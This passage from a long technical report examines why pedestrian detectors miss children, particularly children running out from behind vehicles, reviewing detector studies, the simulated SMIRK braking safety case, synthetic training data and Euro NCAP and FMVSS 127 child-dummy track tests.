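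The eight detectors included three versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector from 2025. At a confidence threshold of 0.25 they missed 22.5% of people on average, with these differences between groups:

| Comparison | Additional misses, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Legs closed instead of open | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight instead of bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side instead of the front | 3.0 |
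| Seen from the side instead of the back | 6.3 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | 4.7 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | 12.2 |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | 21.1 |

A running child's open legs and usually bent elbows make detection easier, but a child crossing the road appears from the side, which makes it harder. Hidden legs matter most, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues give the typical case of a pedestrian behind a vehicle with only the upper body and head showing. The figures in the table can't simply be added up, because a car that hides an ankle generally hides the knee as well.

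People far away are small in the image, so size could have explained the differences between postures. To check this, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people taller than 110 pixels, about half the total. The leg gap hardly changed, from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and the gap between side and front views grew from 3.0 to 4.2. No difference changed direction, and the effect of hidden joints persisted. The control is coarse, since it still groups people 120 pixels tall with people 600 pixels tall, but it makes size an unlikely explanation for the posture results.

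### Three explanations for the gap

Researchers have proposed three causes for the higher miss rate among children, and each predicts something different.

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Few children in the training data | Detectors miss a child more often than an adult with the same pixel height and posture. New images of children narrow the gap. |
| Small size in the image | Detectors miss a child and an adult of the same pixel height equally often. Sharper images narrow the gap. |
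| Unusual posture | Detectors find children who stand or walk like adults as often as adults of the same pixel height. The extra misses are among children who run, bend down or sit. |

Children's smaller size could account for much of the gap. In the 2020 audit of JAAD, the miss rate for small, clearly visible pedestrians more than doubled from one height group to the next smaller one. At the same distance, a child of 1.10 metres appears 65% as tall as an adult of 1.70 metres, a difference of about one height group. Size alone could therefore roughly double the miss rate, which is close to Li and colleagues' average ratio of 1.8. The fivefold difference for the two R-CNN detectors is harder to attribute to size, unless their miss rates depend on size more than the JAAD detector's did.

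Li and colleagues also favour size, but their evidence for it is weak. The boxes of children and of undetected pedestrians in their data both stay below 400 pixels in height and 200 in width, but many adults in street images have small boxes too. A better test would pair each child with adults of the same pixel height in the same data set and compare the miss rates. Li and colleagues have published their labels, with 33 adults for every child, so anyone could do this without collecting new images.

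In *Age Should Not Matter*, Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2022) varied the size of the people in the images. Their detector, SSD, rescales every image to a fixed size before analysing it, so changing that size made everyone larger or smaller. When they increased it from 150 to 600 pixels a side, the miss rate for children fell from 21.2% to 15.4% in two of three training configurations and from 17.3% to 15.4% in the third. The rate for adults fell by about one percentage point or less. They concluded that size was a major cause of the difference between children and adults.

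The direction of this result is plausible, but it is based on very few children. Every reported miss rate for children is a multiple of 1/52, which implies that the test images contained 52 children. The improvement therefore means that three more children were detected in two configurations and one more in the third.

A simulator can produce as many children as the researcher wants. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, filled a simulated town with one type of pedestrian at a time and ran DETR, a general detector trained on everyday photographs. DETR did worse on child-sized figures overall, but the difference disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. This is weaker evidence for the size explanation than it seems, because the comparison by distance used the detector's average confidence in the pedestrians it found. A detector that missed half of the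 nearby children and was confident about the rest would also show no difference.

Posture clearly affects detection, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results do not suggest that running itself makes a child harder to detect. None of these studies labelled both age and posture, so none can show whether the missed children were the ones running or bending down.

The training-data explanation is the hardest to isolate. Brandão suspected that the best methods had adapted too closely to the adults who dominate the data. The later results fit this, because the two detectors that missed the fewest adults had the highest ratios. But the size explanation predicts the same pattern, since a detector that finds nearly every large figure will miss mostly small ones.

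Size probably causes a good part of the gap in ordinary street images, but nobody has measured how much training data and posture contribute. Those two factors would probably matter more in dart-outs. With the camera that Feifel and colleagues used, a 1.10-metre child who appears ten metres ahead would be about 270 pixels tall, so small size would no longer be the main problem. The remaining problems would be hidden legs, unfamiliar posture and a lack of similar training examples. If a bonnet 90 centimetres high hides the child up to the chest, the visible part is only about 50 pixels tall.

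### Whether more images of children would help

*Age Should Not Matter* makes the most direct attempt to answer this question. The training images included few children, so the team added mirror images of them. Across three configurations, the miss rate for adults fell by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The rate for children fell by 1.9 points in one configuration and stayed the same in the other two. The team concluded that the shortage of children in the data was not relevant.

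That conclusion goes much too far, because the experiment tested a poor substitute for more data. Mirroring a photograph adds no new children, clothes or postures. The test also included 52 children, so an improvement of 1.9 points means the detector found one more child.

The same paper also contains a hint that balanced training data helps. Its experiment on image size used a training subset with equal numbers of adults and children. At the standard image size, the gap between the two groups was 1.3 to 2.7 points, compared with 4.2 to 5.8 points after training on the full set. Part of this reduction came from missing more adults, and the number of children missed changed by two, one and zero in the three configurations. This is not enough to show that balance helps, but it is about as strong as the evidence that balance does not matter.

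In their section on data imbalance, Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images and found that the age gap remained. The detectors were already trained, so this result shows only that the measured gap does not depend on how many adults are in the test.

Adding more people of all ages to the training data seems to help detect both adults and children. In *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users* (Kogure, Watabe and colleagues, 2021), a detector first trained on 9.7 million automatically labelled boxes improved its miss rate by up to 9.2% for adults and 8.5% for children. These gains are a good reason to use more data, but they would leave the difference between the groups much as it was.

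Results from the 2,000-image collection with many children are more encouraging. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* reports that all five detectors trained on it scored higher for children than for non-vulnerable adults. The best one reached an average precision of 56% for children and 48% for those adults. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its detections are right. Detectors can evidently learn to recognize children. However, the images are mostly web photographs, the annotators skipped people too small to identify, and the detectors also had to tell non-vulnerable adults from elderly people, which they often failed to do. The paper also does not compare these detectors with the same ones trained without the children.

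A narrower gap can also be misleading. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small version of YOLOv12 further on CityPersons, a data set of pedestrians in German traffic. At the 0.25 threshold, the additional misses caused by a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points, which looks like progress. But the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. Assuming that 39% of people had the ankle hidden, which is the average for all joints, the underlying rates would be roughly these:

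| | Ankle visible | Ankle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 7% | 40% |
| After further training | 15% | 36% |

Most of the narrowing would then come from the detector missing more people who were easy to see. The further training also changed how the detector assigns confidence, so a different threshold would give different miss rates. A developer who claims to have closed the gap for children should report the miss rates for both children and adults, at the same number of false alarms, and not just the difference.

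To settle the question, a team could train the same detector twice, once with and once without several thousand new images of children, and compare how often each version misses children and adults of matching pixel height. None of the studies described here did this.

### Newer detectors and finer labels

The results for the YOLOv12 models, the newest detectors in these comparisons, do not include age. They do show that a newer design does not guarantee fewer misses. The largest YOLOv12 model missed 18.9% of people at the 0.25 threshold, whereas Cascade R-CNN, an older design trained extensively on pedestrians, missed 5.6%. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-image detector for young pedestrians, still describes partly hidden children as a critical failure and notes that traditional data sets lack age labels. None of these studies covers vision-language models, which are general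 models that can describe a scene in words.

Some recent studies have detectors label children as a separate class. nuScenes labels children separately, but its standard benchmark merges them with adults, police officers and construction workers into one pedestrian class, whose score depends almost entirely on adults. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) reports that detectors retrained on all the separate classes had an average precision of only 0.1% for children. The 2026 revision of *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) reports that a newer detector, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, averaged 79.8% on the common classes but 9.2% on the rare ones, which include children.

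These figures are not miss rates, because they count a child labelled as an adult as an error. A detector that found every child but called each one an adult would score zero for children, though the car would still brake. Ma and colleagues point out that confusing the two is much better than missing the child altogether. They add that children are hard to recognise with a laser scanner alone, because it registers only a few points on such a small body. A wrong label can still do harm if later software predicts that the "adult" will wait at the kerb.

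Ma and colleagues also describe an earlier method that shows rare objects to the detector more often and pastes copies of them into other scenes. It helps with moderately rare classes such as bicycles, but not much with classes that have only a few examples, such as pushchairs. Running children would be in the second group.

### From single images to a child running out

The people in these tests are mostly standing or walking, and the two main age studies leave out the moment of a dart-out when a child is hardest to detect. Brandão and Li et al. both used the "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, which excludes anyone largely hidden, so neither study would have counted a child whose head had just appeared above a bonnet. Khoshkdahan et al. included partly hidden people, but their category of open legs groups running children with strolling adults.

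Single images also leave open how often a car would miss the child altogether. Suppose a detector misses 26% of children in each frame, as Faster R-CNN did, and has five frames in which to react in time. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the child in all five would be

0.26⁵ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If instead a detector that fails on the first frame also fails on the next four, the chance of missing the child in all five is still 26%. The true figure is probably closer to 26%, since misses tend to come in consecutive frames. A developer can find out only by running the detector on sequences in which a child emerges from behind a vehicle and counting missed sequences instead of missed frames.

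## SMIRK, a safety case built on simulated pedestrians

Engineers can simulate a child running into the road as often as they like without putting anyone at risk. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the machine-learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians built using simulated images. SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs only inside ESI Pro-SiVIC, a driving simulator used in industry. Its code, its 185 GB of images and the evidence for all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes are public, so outsiders can check the argument from simulated data to a claim of safety.

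### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK has a radar and a forward-facing camera that takes ten images a second. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest image to its detector, a small YOLOv5 network that the team trained from scratch to find pedestrians. At its top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the performance requirements apply up to 80 metres.

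If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, called an autoencoder, checks whether the object resembles the training data (an out-of-distribution check). The autoencoder compresses the image into far fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar objects worse than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error marks the object as unfamiliar, and SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. If the object is familiar, SMIRK applies a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground, and brakes with full force.

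The check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something like a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues point out that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but can do nothing about a sudden full stop. This argument works for driver assistance but would fail for a robotaxi, which has no driver to brake.

### Eight pedestrians on an empty road

The operational design domain is a single-lane country road between open fields, in clear daylight with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. There are no parked vehicles, so the data include running children but none who run out from behind a van.

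The team took eight pedestrian models from the simulator's catalogue: three women and three men in casual or office clothes, a male construction worker, and a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. Each appeared in the same 616 scenarios. In 560 of them the pedestrian crossed the road, and the direction, angle, distance and speed varied. In the other 56, the pedestrian moved along the road. The team also sent five plain shapes across the road as examples of objects that are not people.

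In half of the scenarios, the pedestrian moves at 3 or 4 metres per second, which the team counts as running. The boy runs in 308 scenarios, and recording as many real dart-outs would take millions of hours at the rate assumed earlier. The simulator also labels every pixel, so nobody has to draw bounding boxes by hand.

The team divided the models among the three data sets that AMLAS requires:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
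|---|---|---|
| Development | Two men, one woman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | One man, one woman | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | One woman, the construction worker, the boy | Cube, pyramid |

The detector was therefore trained on three adults, and no child appeared in its data until the final test. This makes SMIRK a small experiment on whether a detector trained only on adults will detect a child.

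### Results for running pedestrians and for the boy

The miss rates below come from the published counts for the verification data, some of them by subtraction.

| Group | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, all distances | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Running, all distances | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Touching the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |
| Adults within 80 m | 0.12% | 2.6% |
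| Boy within 80 m | 0.18% | 0.58% |
| Adults beyond 80 m | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Boy beyond 80 m | 24% | 24% |

Within 80 metres, the detector found the boy almost as reliably as the adults, although its training data included no children. Beyond 80 metres, it missed him in almost a quarter of the images. With SMIRK's camera, a child 1.10 metres tall is about 12 pixels high at 80 metres, compared with 19 for an adult of 1.70 metres. The result supports the view that small size explains much of the gap between children and adults. But it comes from one boy in one outfit, on a road with nothing else in view, where detection is far easier than on a city street.

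The detector missed running pedestrians less often than walking ones, but about 95% of all its misses were of the distant boy, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of running. Borg and colleagues report results for running pedestrians and for children separately, but not for running children. Their "occluded" group consists of people partly outside the image, so it does not cover a child hidden by an object.

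The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. The two collisions happened in the two scenarios closest to a dart-out, with the pedestrian starting only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The detector detected the pedestrian in both, but one car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact, and the other, travelling at 16 metres per second, hardly slowed.

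The 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations, cover every pair of values but can miss a combination of three. Four scenarios use the boy. Only one lists him as running, and in it he starts more than 50 metres from the car. The published table omits his speed for the scenario where he starts close to the car.

### A safety check that rejects unfamiliar people

Without the out-of-distribution check, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false positives. The check reduced false positives from 330 to 23 within 80 metres, but it increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker and 203 were of the boy.

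The check worked as designed. The training data contained no construction workers, so the check flagged one as unfamiliar and SMIRK ignored him. This is a dangerous response to people missing from the training data, because it discards pedestrians the detector has already found. A child in a carnival costume could be ignored in the same way. A developer who cites such a check as protection against gaps in the data needs to show what the car does when the check flags something as unfamiliar. Slowing down would be much safer than carrying on.

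The team switched the check off for objects closer than ten metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. They attribute this failure to a shortage of close-up training images and consider that shortage reasonable for country roads. It would be much harder to accept for a residential street.

The additional misses may also have broken one of SMIRK's requirements. In 99% of sequences of five images, the detector must miss a pedestrian no more than once, so 1% of sequences may fail. With the check, 2.3% failed, which the results table counts as a pass because it uses a limit of 3%. One of the limits may be a misprint, or the team may have changed it. If 1% is correct, neither version of SMIRK meets every requirement, because the version with the check fails this one and the version without it exceeds the limit on false positives.

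### How the team justified the gaps

Borg and colleagues limited the pedestrians in SMIRK's domain to those in the simulator's catalogue, so the data cover every type of pedestrian in the domain by definition. The domain has no girls because the catalogue has no model of a girl. That is acceptable for software that will never leave the simulator, but a carmaker who did the same would be defining the public by what the available software can simulate.

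To justify the proportion of children, the team compared the data with Swedish statistics. People under 20 make up 23% of the population, 27% of pedestrians in collisions with vehicles and 12% of those killed. One of the eight pedestrian models is a child, or 12.5%, and the team says it designed the data to resemble fatal accidents. Matching all collisions would have required two children among the eight. The 12.5% also applies only to the data as a whole. The development data contain no children, yet the team claims in its AMLAS argument that each of the three data sets is sufficient.

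Because there were so few pedestrian models, the team divided them among the data sets so that each test used figures new to the detector. The split is sensible, but a larger catalogue would have allowed different children in every data set.

The best rationale is for the detector's weakness with the distant boy. The team measured the weakness, attributed it to the small number of pixels he occupies, showed that the detector met its requirements for children within 80 metres, and recorded the problem in the log of erroneous behaviour. A reviewer can check each step and knows the distance at which the justification stops applying.

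### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

If the detector had found the boy in all 308 runs, its miss rate for this boy in this simulator would be at most about 1%, by the rule of three. That bound would not apply to children in general, because the sample contains only one child.

AMLAS requires developers to show that the differences between simulation and reality do not materially affect safety, and that the test platform represents the one on which the system will operate. SMIRK meets the second condition trivially because it operates in the simulator. Borg and colleagues write that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to one.

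They do list several differences that would matter. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in a scene unless a script puts it there, so the detector has little chance to learn what is not a pedestrian. It learned to tell people from plain shapes only after the team added images of cylinders to the training data. All the pedestrians also share one radar signature. If a real child reflected radar more weakly than an adult, the radar might detect the child late, and SMIRK would not check the camera image until then.

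Developers can measure such differences at several levels. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real*, compare whole scenarios. They extracted the weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision from simulated collisions in DeepScenario, a public collection, and from reports of real collisions involving self-driving cars in California. They then compared how often each value of these attributes occurred, and converted the scenarios to lists of numbers to measure the distances between them. The frequencies differed significantly, but the simulated collisions resembled real ones by the distance measure.

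Neither measure would be enough to assess the data for dart-outs. None of the five attributes describes a pedestrian's appearance or movement. A difference in frequencies is also not necessarily a fault, since a good test set should contain far more running children than the accident reports do.

A more direct method, which Song and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, is to repeat a proving-ground test in the simulator and accept the simulator if the results differ by less than a set tolerance. For a dart-out, engineers could compare how many frames the detector needs to find a child dummy on the track with how many it needs to find the dummy's simulated copy. They would have to set the tolerance beforehand.

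Engineers can also train a detector on simulated data and test it on real data. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a detector that uses laser-scanner data. The detector's average precision on KITTI, a set of German street recordings, was 48.0% after training on KITTI, 19.9% after training on simulated scenes, and 21.7% after training on A2D2, another set of real recordings. Much of the apparent gap between simulation and reality may therefore be the ordinary gap between two data sets with different sensors and streets, and a developer should report both gaps.

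### MoreSMIRK and PCICF

Simulated scenes can also serve as a catalogue for checking what real recordings contain. Gu and colleagues extended SMIRK to groups of pedestrians and called the result MoreSMIRK. Pedestrians can start from either side of the road as one person, two close together, two with a gap between them, or three in a row, which gives eight patterns with people crossing in one direction. Pairing each of the four groups from the left with each of the four from the right, at six time offsets, adds 96 patterns, for a total of 104.

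Their software, PCICF, matches real video against these patterns. It detects and tracks the pedestrians, then measures how much they overlap each of six regions across the road in front of the car. It combines the six values for each frame into a single number by interleaving their binary digits. Plotted over time, the numbers form stripes like a barcode, which PCICF compares with the barcodes of the 104 patterns.

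Gu and colleagues tested PCICF on 158 crossings from PIE, the Toronto data set. For people crossing alone, it identified the right pattern in 85% of crossings from the left and 80% from the right. Its mistakes included counting a person printed on the side of a tram. It did much worse on the eight crossings with people coming from both sides, and the paper calls only two of those results trustworthy. In one of the two, PCICF counted three people when there were two.

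Even so, the catalogue makes gaps easy to see. These recordings contain only eight two-way crossings, so they can represent few of the 96 two-way patterns, and a developer could list the missing ones by name. But the reported accuracy doesn't show how well PCICF would search unsorted video, because the team had already picked out the crossings by hand.

PCICF could not yet find a child darting into traffic. Its simulated pedestrians have a fixed size and speed, so no pattern represents a child or a runner. The software also keeps only people who cross from one side of the road to the other, which could exclude a child who stops in the lane or turns back. Developers could add patterns for these cases, but PCICF would still depend on a detector to find the child first.

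### Generative driving simulators

SMIRK's scenes come from a conventional simulator, in which artists model each object and scripts move it. Newer systems learn from recorded driving to generate video directly. According to its 2025 paper, *GAIA-2*, from the British company Wayve, generates matching views for several cameras and lets engineers specify what happens in the scene. Waymo (2026) describes a model that produces both camera and laser-scanner data, with examples including a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac.

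Such systems address one of SMIRK's main weaknesses, because their backgrounds have much of the variety of real streets, but their labels are harder to trust. A conventional simulator records where it placed the child, while a generative model may draw the child slightly elsewhere, or with a leg missing, so someone has to check the labels again. Older simulators have trouble with realistic movement too: *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) lists unrealistic motion or a lack of natural interaction among the limitations of several simulated data sets.

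Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that tests with its next model, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving results and that rejections of synthetic tests have fallen fivefold. This is encouraging, but a safety case would need the actual rejection rate, since a fivefold fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. It would also need the results for pedestrians.

A less ambitious method inserts simulated people into real photographs. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with street scenes from the Cityscapes data set, using a network that learns to match the lighting. The background is real, and the pedestrian's exact position is still known.

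### Do synthetic pedestrians improve detection on real roads?

Bhowmick and colleagues provide the clearest measurements for pedestrians. They trained a camera-based detector on 6,000 real images, with and without 6,000 simulated ones. The simulated images raised average precision from 88.0% to 91.7% on KITTI and from 67.3% to 70.0% on BDD100K, a set of American recordings.

More real images might have helped as much as the simulated ones. In a separate experiment, a detector trained on 8,000 real images from BDD100K reached 68.7%, 1.4 points above the 6,000-image result. Adding 6,000 simulated images gained 2.7 points. The real images therefore helped more per image, although these are small differences between single training runs. The comparison hardly matters for dart-outs, since the additional real images do not exist.

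Replacing half of the real training images with simulated ones lowered average precision on BDD100K from 68.7% to 54.9%. Adding simulated scenes also lowered the laser-scanner detector's result on KITTI, from 48.0% to about 45%. A developer can't assume that data that help one sensor will help another.

The simulated pedestrians in this study had different faces on the same body. At 20 metres a face is only a few pixels wide, so the variety of faces probably explains little of the improvement. The study includes no comparison with a single face. The method can give the model a child's face but not a child's body.

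*SynthDrive* (2025) reports that synthetic data improved the detection of rare objects. Adding 20% synthetic data improved motorcycle detection by 4.0 points, and synthetic warning tripods and folding signs raised average precision for those objects by 3.5 points. These objects are rigid and look much alike, whereas a running child changes shape with every step. For pedestrians, *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026) cites an earlier data set, PedSynth, which improved predictions of whether someone would cross, particularly for rare crossing events. That is closer to a dart-out, but PedSynth shows one person at a time, and both its images and SMIRK's training images come from a stationary vehicle.

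The benefit of synthetic images also varies with distance. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested two detectors in an area for which they had no real training images. Adding synthetic images, including some from a simulated copy of the area, to real images from elsewhere raised the detectors' scores by 10.0 and 5.3 points for objects 30 to 50 metres away. Within 15 metres, where a child running out leaves the least time to brake, each gained only 0.3 points, though both already scored above 84%. The test used ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show whether synthetic dart-outs would help with real ones. The paper's example of a rare event is a recorded scene altered so that a car overtakes and stops.

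## Track tests with child dummies

Track tests use a real car, with its own camera and tyres, and a dummy in place of the child. Safety organisations use them to assess automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent. Euro NCAP, which gives European cars their safety star ratings, publishes the most detailed instructions for a test with a hidden child.

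### How engineers stage a dart-out

The dummy is about 1.15 metres tall, the size of a child of six or seven, and has jointed legs that swing as a moving platform carries it across the track. Two dark parked cars hide it: a small family car right beside its path and a small SUV behind that. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies that the dummy starts four metres from the middle of the test car's path and crosses one metre in front of the family car, and that the test car passes the SUV with a gap of one metre.

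Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), robots steer the test car and hold its speed. Engineers time the dummy's movement so that, if the car did not brake, it would hit the dummy with either the middle of its front or a point a quarter of the car's width in from one side. The car may stray from its line by at most 5 centimetres, and the dummy's speed may vary by at most 0.2 km/h.

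The child scenario combines six car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h with three impact points, giving 18 combinations in daylight and another 18 at night with low beams. A car that avoids the dummy gets full points for that combination. In the 60 km/h tests, a car that hits the dummy gets three quarters of the points if the impact speed is at most 10 km/h, half if it is at most 20, a quarter if it is at most 30, and none above that. The whole scenario is worth 2.5 of the protocol's 60 points.

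### A running child at walking pace

Euro NCAP describes the child as running, but the dummy moves at 5 km/h, the same speed as the walking adult dummy. This makes the test much easier than a real dart-out.

If the test car is 1.8 metres wide, the parked cars are 1.9 metres from the middle of its path, and the camera has a clear view of the dummy from about 2 metres out. At 5 km/h the dummy covers those 2 metres in 1.44 seconds. A child running at 3 metres per second (11 km/h) would cover them in 0.67 seconds. If the car travels at speed v, the child at speed u, and the car needs 0.4 seconds to react, the distance left for braking is

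d = v × (2.0 / u − 0.4)

and the impact speed is √(v² − 2ad), where a is the deceleration. On the dry surface that Euro NCAP requires, a car can brake at about 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity. The results are:

| Car speed | Child at 5 km/h | Child at 8 km/h | Child at 11 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | No impact | No impact | 20 km/h |
| 40 km/h | No impact | 18 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 50 km/h | No impact | 30 km/h | 41 km/h |
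| 60 km/h | No impact | 41 km/h | 51 km/h |

The figures are optimistic, because real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Even so, a good car that can avoid the dummy at every test speed would hit a child running at 11 km/h if the car were travelling at 30 km/h or more. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car travelling at 40 km/h would hit even the slow dummy, with an impact speed of about 27 km/h. A full score therefore does not show that the car can stop for a running child, however good its detector is.

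### What the law requires

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary. UN Regulation 152 sets the legal minimum for AEB in cars and vans in the countries that apply it, including EU members. In the United States, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, adopted the FMVSS 127 standard for light vehicles in 2024. The three sets of tests differ most in whether anything hides the pedestrian.

| | Euro NCAP child scenario | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 child scenario |
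|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Child, 5 km/h | Pedestrian, 5 km/h | Child, 5 km/h |
| Car speed | 10–60 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | 10–50 km/h |
| Obstruction | Two parked cars | None | Two parked vehicles |
| Light | Day and night | Day | Day |
| Result required | Points fall as impact speed rises | No contact at lower speeds, a limited impact speed at higher ones | No contact |

Regulation 152 limits its pedestrian requirement to people who cross in plain view, so approval under it is no evidence of how a car responds to a child hidden behind a van. FMVSS 127 includes a test with a hidden child, and it is stricter than Euro NCAP in one respect, because a car fails if it slows down but still hits the dummy.

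Carmakers do not have to meet the American standard yet. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that in January 2025 the industry's trade association asked a federal court to review the standard. The court paused the case the following month while the new administration reconsidered the rule. Most manufacturers still have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite its title, the announcement has not changed the deadline, because the public has 60 days from formal publication to comment on the proposal.

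Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure supports the claim less than it appears to, because a car can have AEB and still fail a no-contact test. But NHTSA's reasons don't justify delaying the whole standard. The agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, whereas the child test takes place in daylight at no more than 50 km/h. NHTSA could have kept the 2029 date for that test and postponed the others.

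### Choosing scenarios from crash data

Test designers try to pick the situations in which cars most often hit people. For the 2026 conference paper *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues examined German and Swedish crash records to find these situations. The team included engineers from a Swedish test track, Toyota and Volvo, and researchers from two insurers.

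Conflicts in which the car and the pedestrian both go straight and their paths cross account for 52–53% of car-to-pedestrian crashes and 63–71% of deaths in Swedish data and in German data corrected for oversampling of such crashes. The uncorrected German figures are 69% and 82%. These results support Euro NCAP's decision to have the child dummy cross straight in front of the car, although the paper gives no separate figures for children.

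Something hid the pedestrian in 41% of the straight-crossing crashes in the German data and in at least 37% of those in the Swedish insurance data. To find out what, Petersson and colleagues went through 140 crashes one by one, using photographs, reconstructions and images from the cars' own cameras. The view was partly or wholly blocked in 67 of them:

| What blocked the view | Crashes |
|---|---|
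| Moving or temporarily stopped vehicles | 32 |
| Parked vehicles | 12 |
| Signposts and fences | 10 |
| Buildings | 7 |
| Trees and hedges | 6 |

The researchers did not choose these cases at random, so the proportions are only suggestive. Still, vehicles in traffic outnumber parked ones by more than two to one, and Euro NCAP's child test has only parked ones. A developer who makes up for missing data by having the vehicle slow down beside parked cars would not protect a child who runs out from between cars waiting in a queue.

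The crash sites were also far more cluttered than a test track. Posts, fences, bins or similar objects were present in 124 of the 140 cases, whereas Euro NCAP allows only the parked cars within five metres of either side of the car's path. Pedestrians in the reconstructed German crashes moved at about 7 km/h on average, but their speeds varied widely, so many were considerably faster than the dummy.

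### What Euro NCAP changed in 2026

Petersson and colleagues made proposals for Euro NCAP's "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard tests. The laboratory can test four of them in the child scenario: a human driver takes over from the robots shortly before the encounter, the dummy moves 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, it starts a quarter closer to the car's path, or it crosses at an angle. For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly selects one of the layers that the manufacturer says its car can handle.

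The faster dummy is the most valuable addition, because 8 km/h is at least a slow run. Euro NCAP requires only that the car stay out of the lowest scoring band in that variation, presumably because avoiding the dummy becomes impossible at higher speeds. The closer start adds much less, because a camera would record almost the same event. The dummy sets off three metres from the middle of the car's path instead of four, but it is still behind the parked cars for the first metre.

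Two further variations change how the parked cars hide the child. In one, the child comes out from between the two cars, which Petersson and colleagues had found missing from the existing tests. In the other, the SUV and the family car swap places, putting the taller vehicle next to the child. Both variations are closer to what happens on residential streets, but laboratories run them only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks.

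No routine test covers a child who looks different from the dummy. For changes in colour, shape or accessories, manufacturers submit field data, which is evidence from real driving that the system can detect and classify such people. Because fleets record so few children running into the road, this data will mostly show that the car recognises children who are walking or standing still.

Manufacturers also have little incentive to do this work well. In the child scenario, ten robustness layers are worth a quarter of a point in total, so the appearance layer is worth only 0.025 points out of the protocol's 60.

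### Results for current cars

NHTSA's preliminary results for 2025 models are the most recent. They show that the problem is not solved for pedestrians and vehicles in general. The agency's announcement gives no figures for individual cars or for the test with the hidden child, so it does not show how current cars perform in that test.

Hsu published more detailed results in 2023 for eleven cars that approached a pedestrian dummy at 40 km/h. The dummy crossed from the near side or the far side, stood still with its back to the car, or walked away from it. The tests took place in daylight and at night, with low and high beams. Hsu recorded whether and when the car warned its driver, which shows whether the system had detected the dummy but not whether the car would have stopped.

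Some cars performed differently depending on whether the dummy was crossing, and some took longer to react when it was not. Results with high beams were similar to those in daylight, while results at night differed significantly. Hsu found no pattern that held for all eleven cars. A manufacturer therefore can't assume a car that detects a crossing dummy by day will also detect one in another position or light, and has even less reason to assume it will detect a real child.

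### What a pass proves

A pass is evidence about the whole system, because the detector has to find the dummy, the software has to identify an imminent collision, and the brakes have to work, all within about a second and a half. A detector that does well on still images can be useless in a car if the software waits for ten more frames to confirm a detection. The track test would expose that delay, and engineers can measure it because the instruments record when braking begins.

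The tests give much weaker evidence on whether the detector would find a real child. Every manufacturer knows the dummy's shape, its leg movement, the colour and size of the parked cars, and the distances. Engineers can buy the dummy, film it thousands of times on their own track and add the images to the training data. They can also adjust the braking software for an object that emerges at 5 km/h, one metre in front of a parked car. None of this is cheating, and some of it may help real children, but a car tuned in this way could score full points and still miss a child in a carnival costume. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to withhold verification data from the people who train the model.

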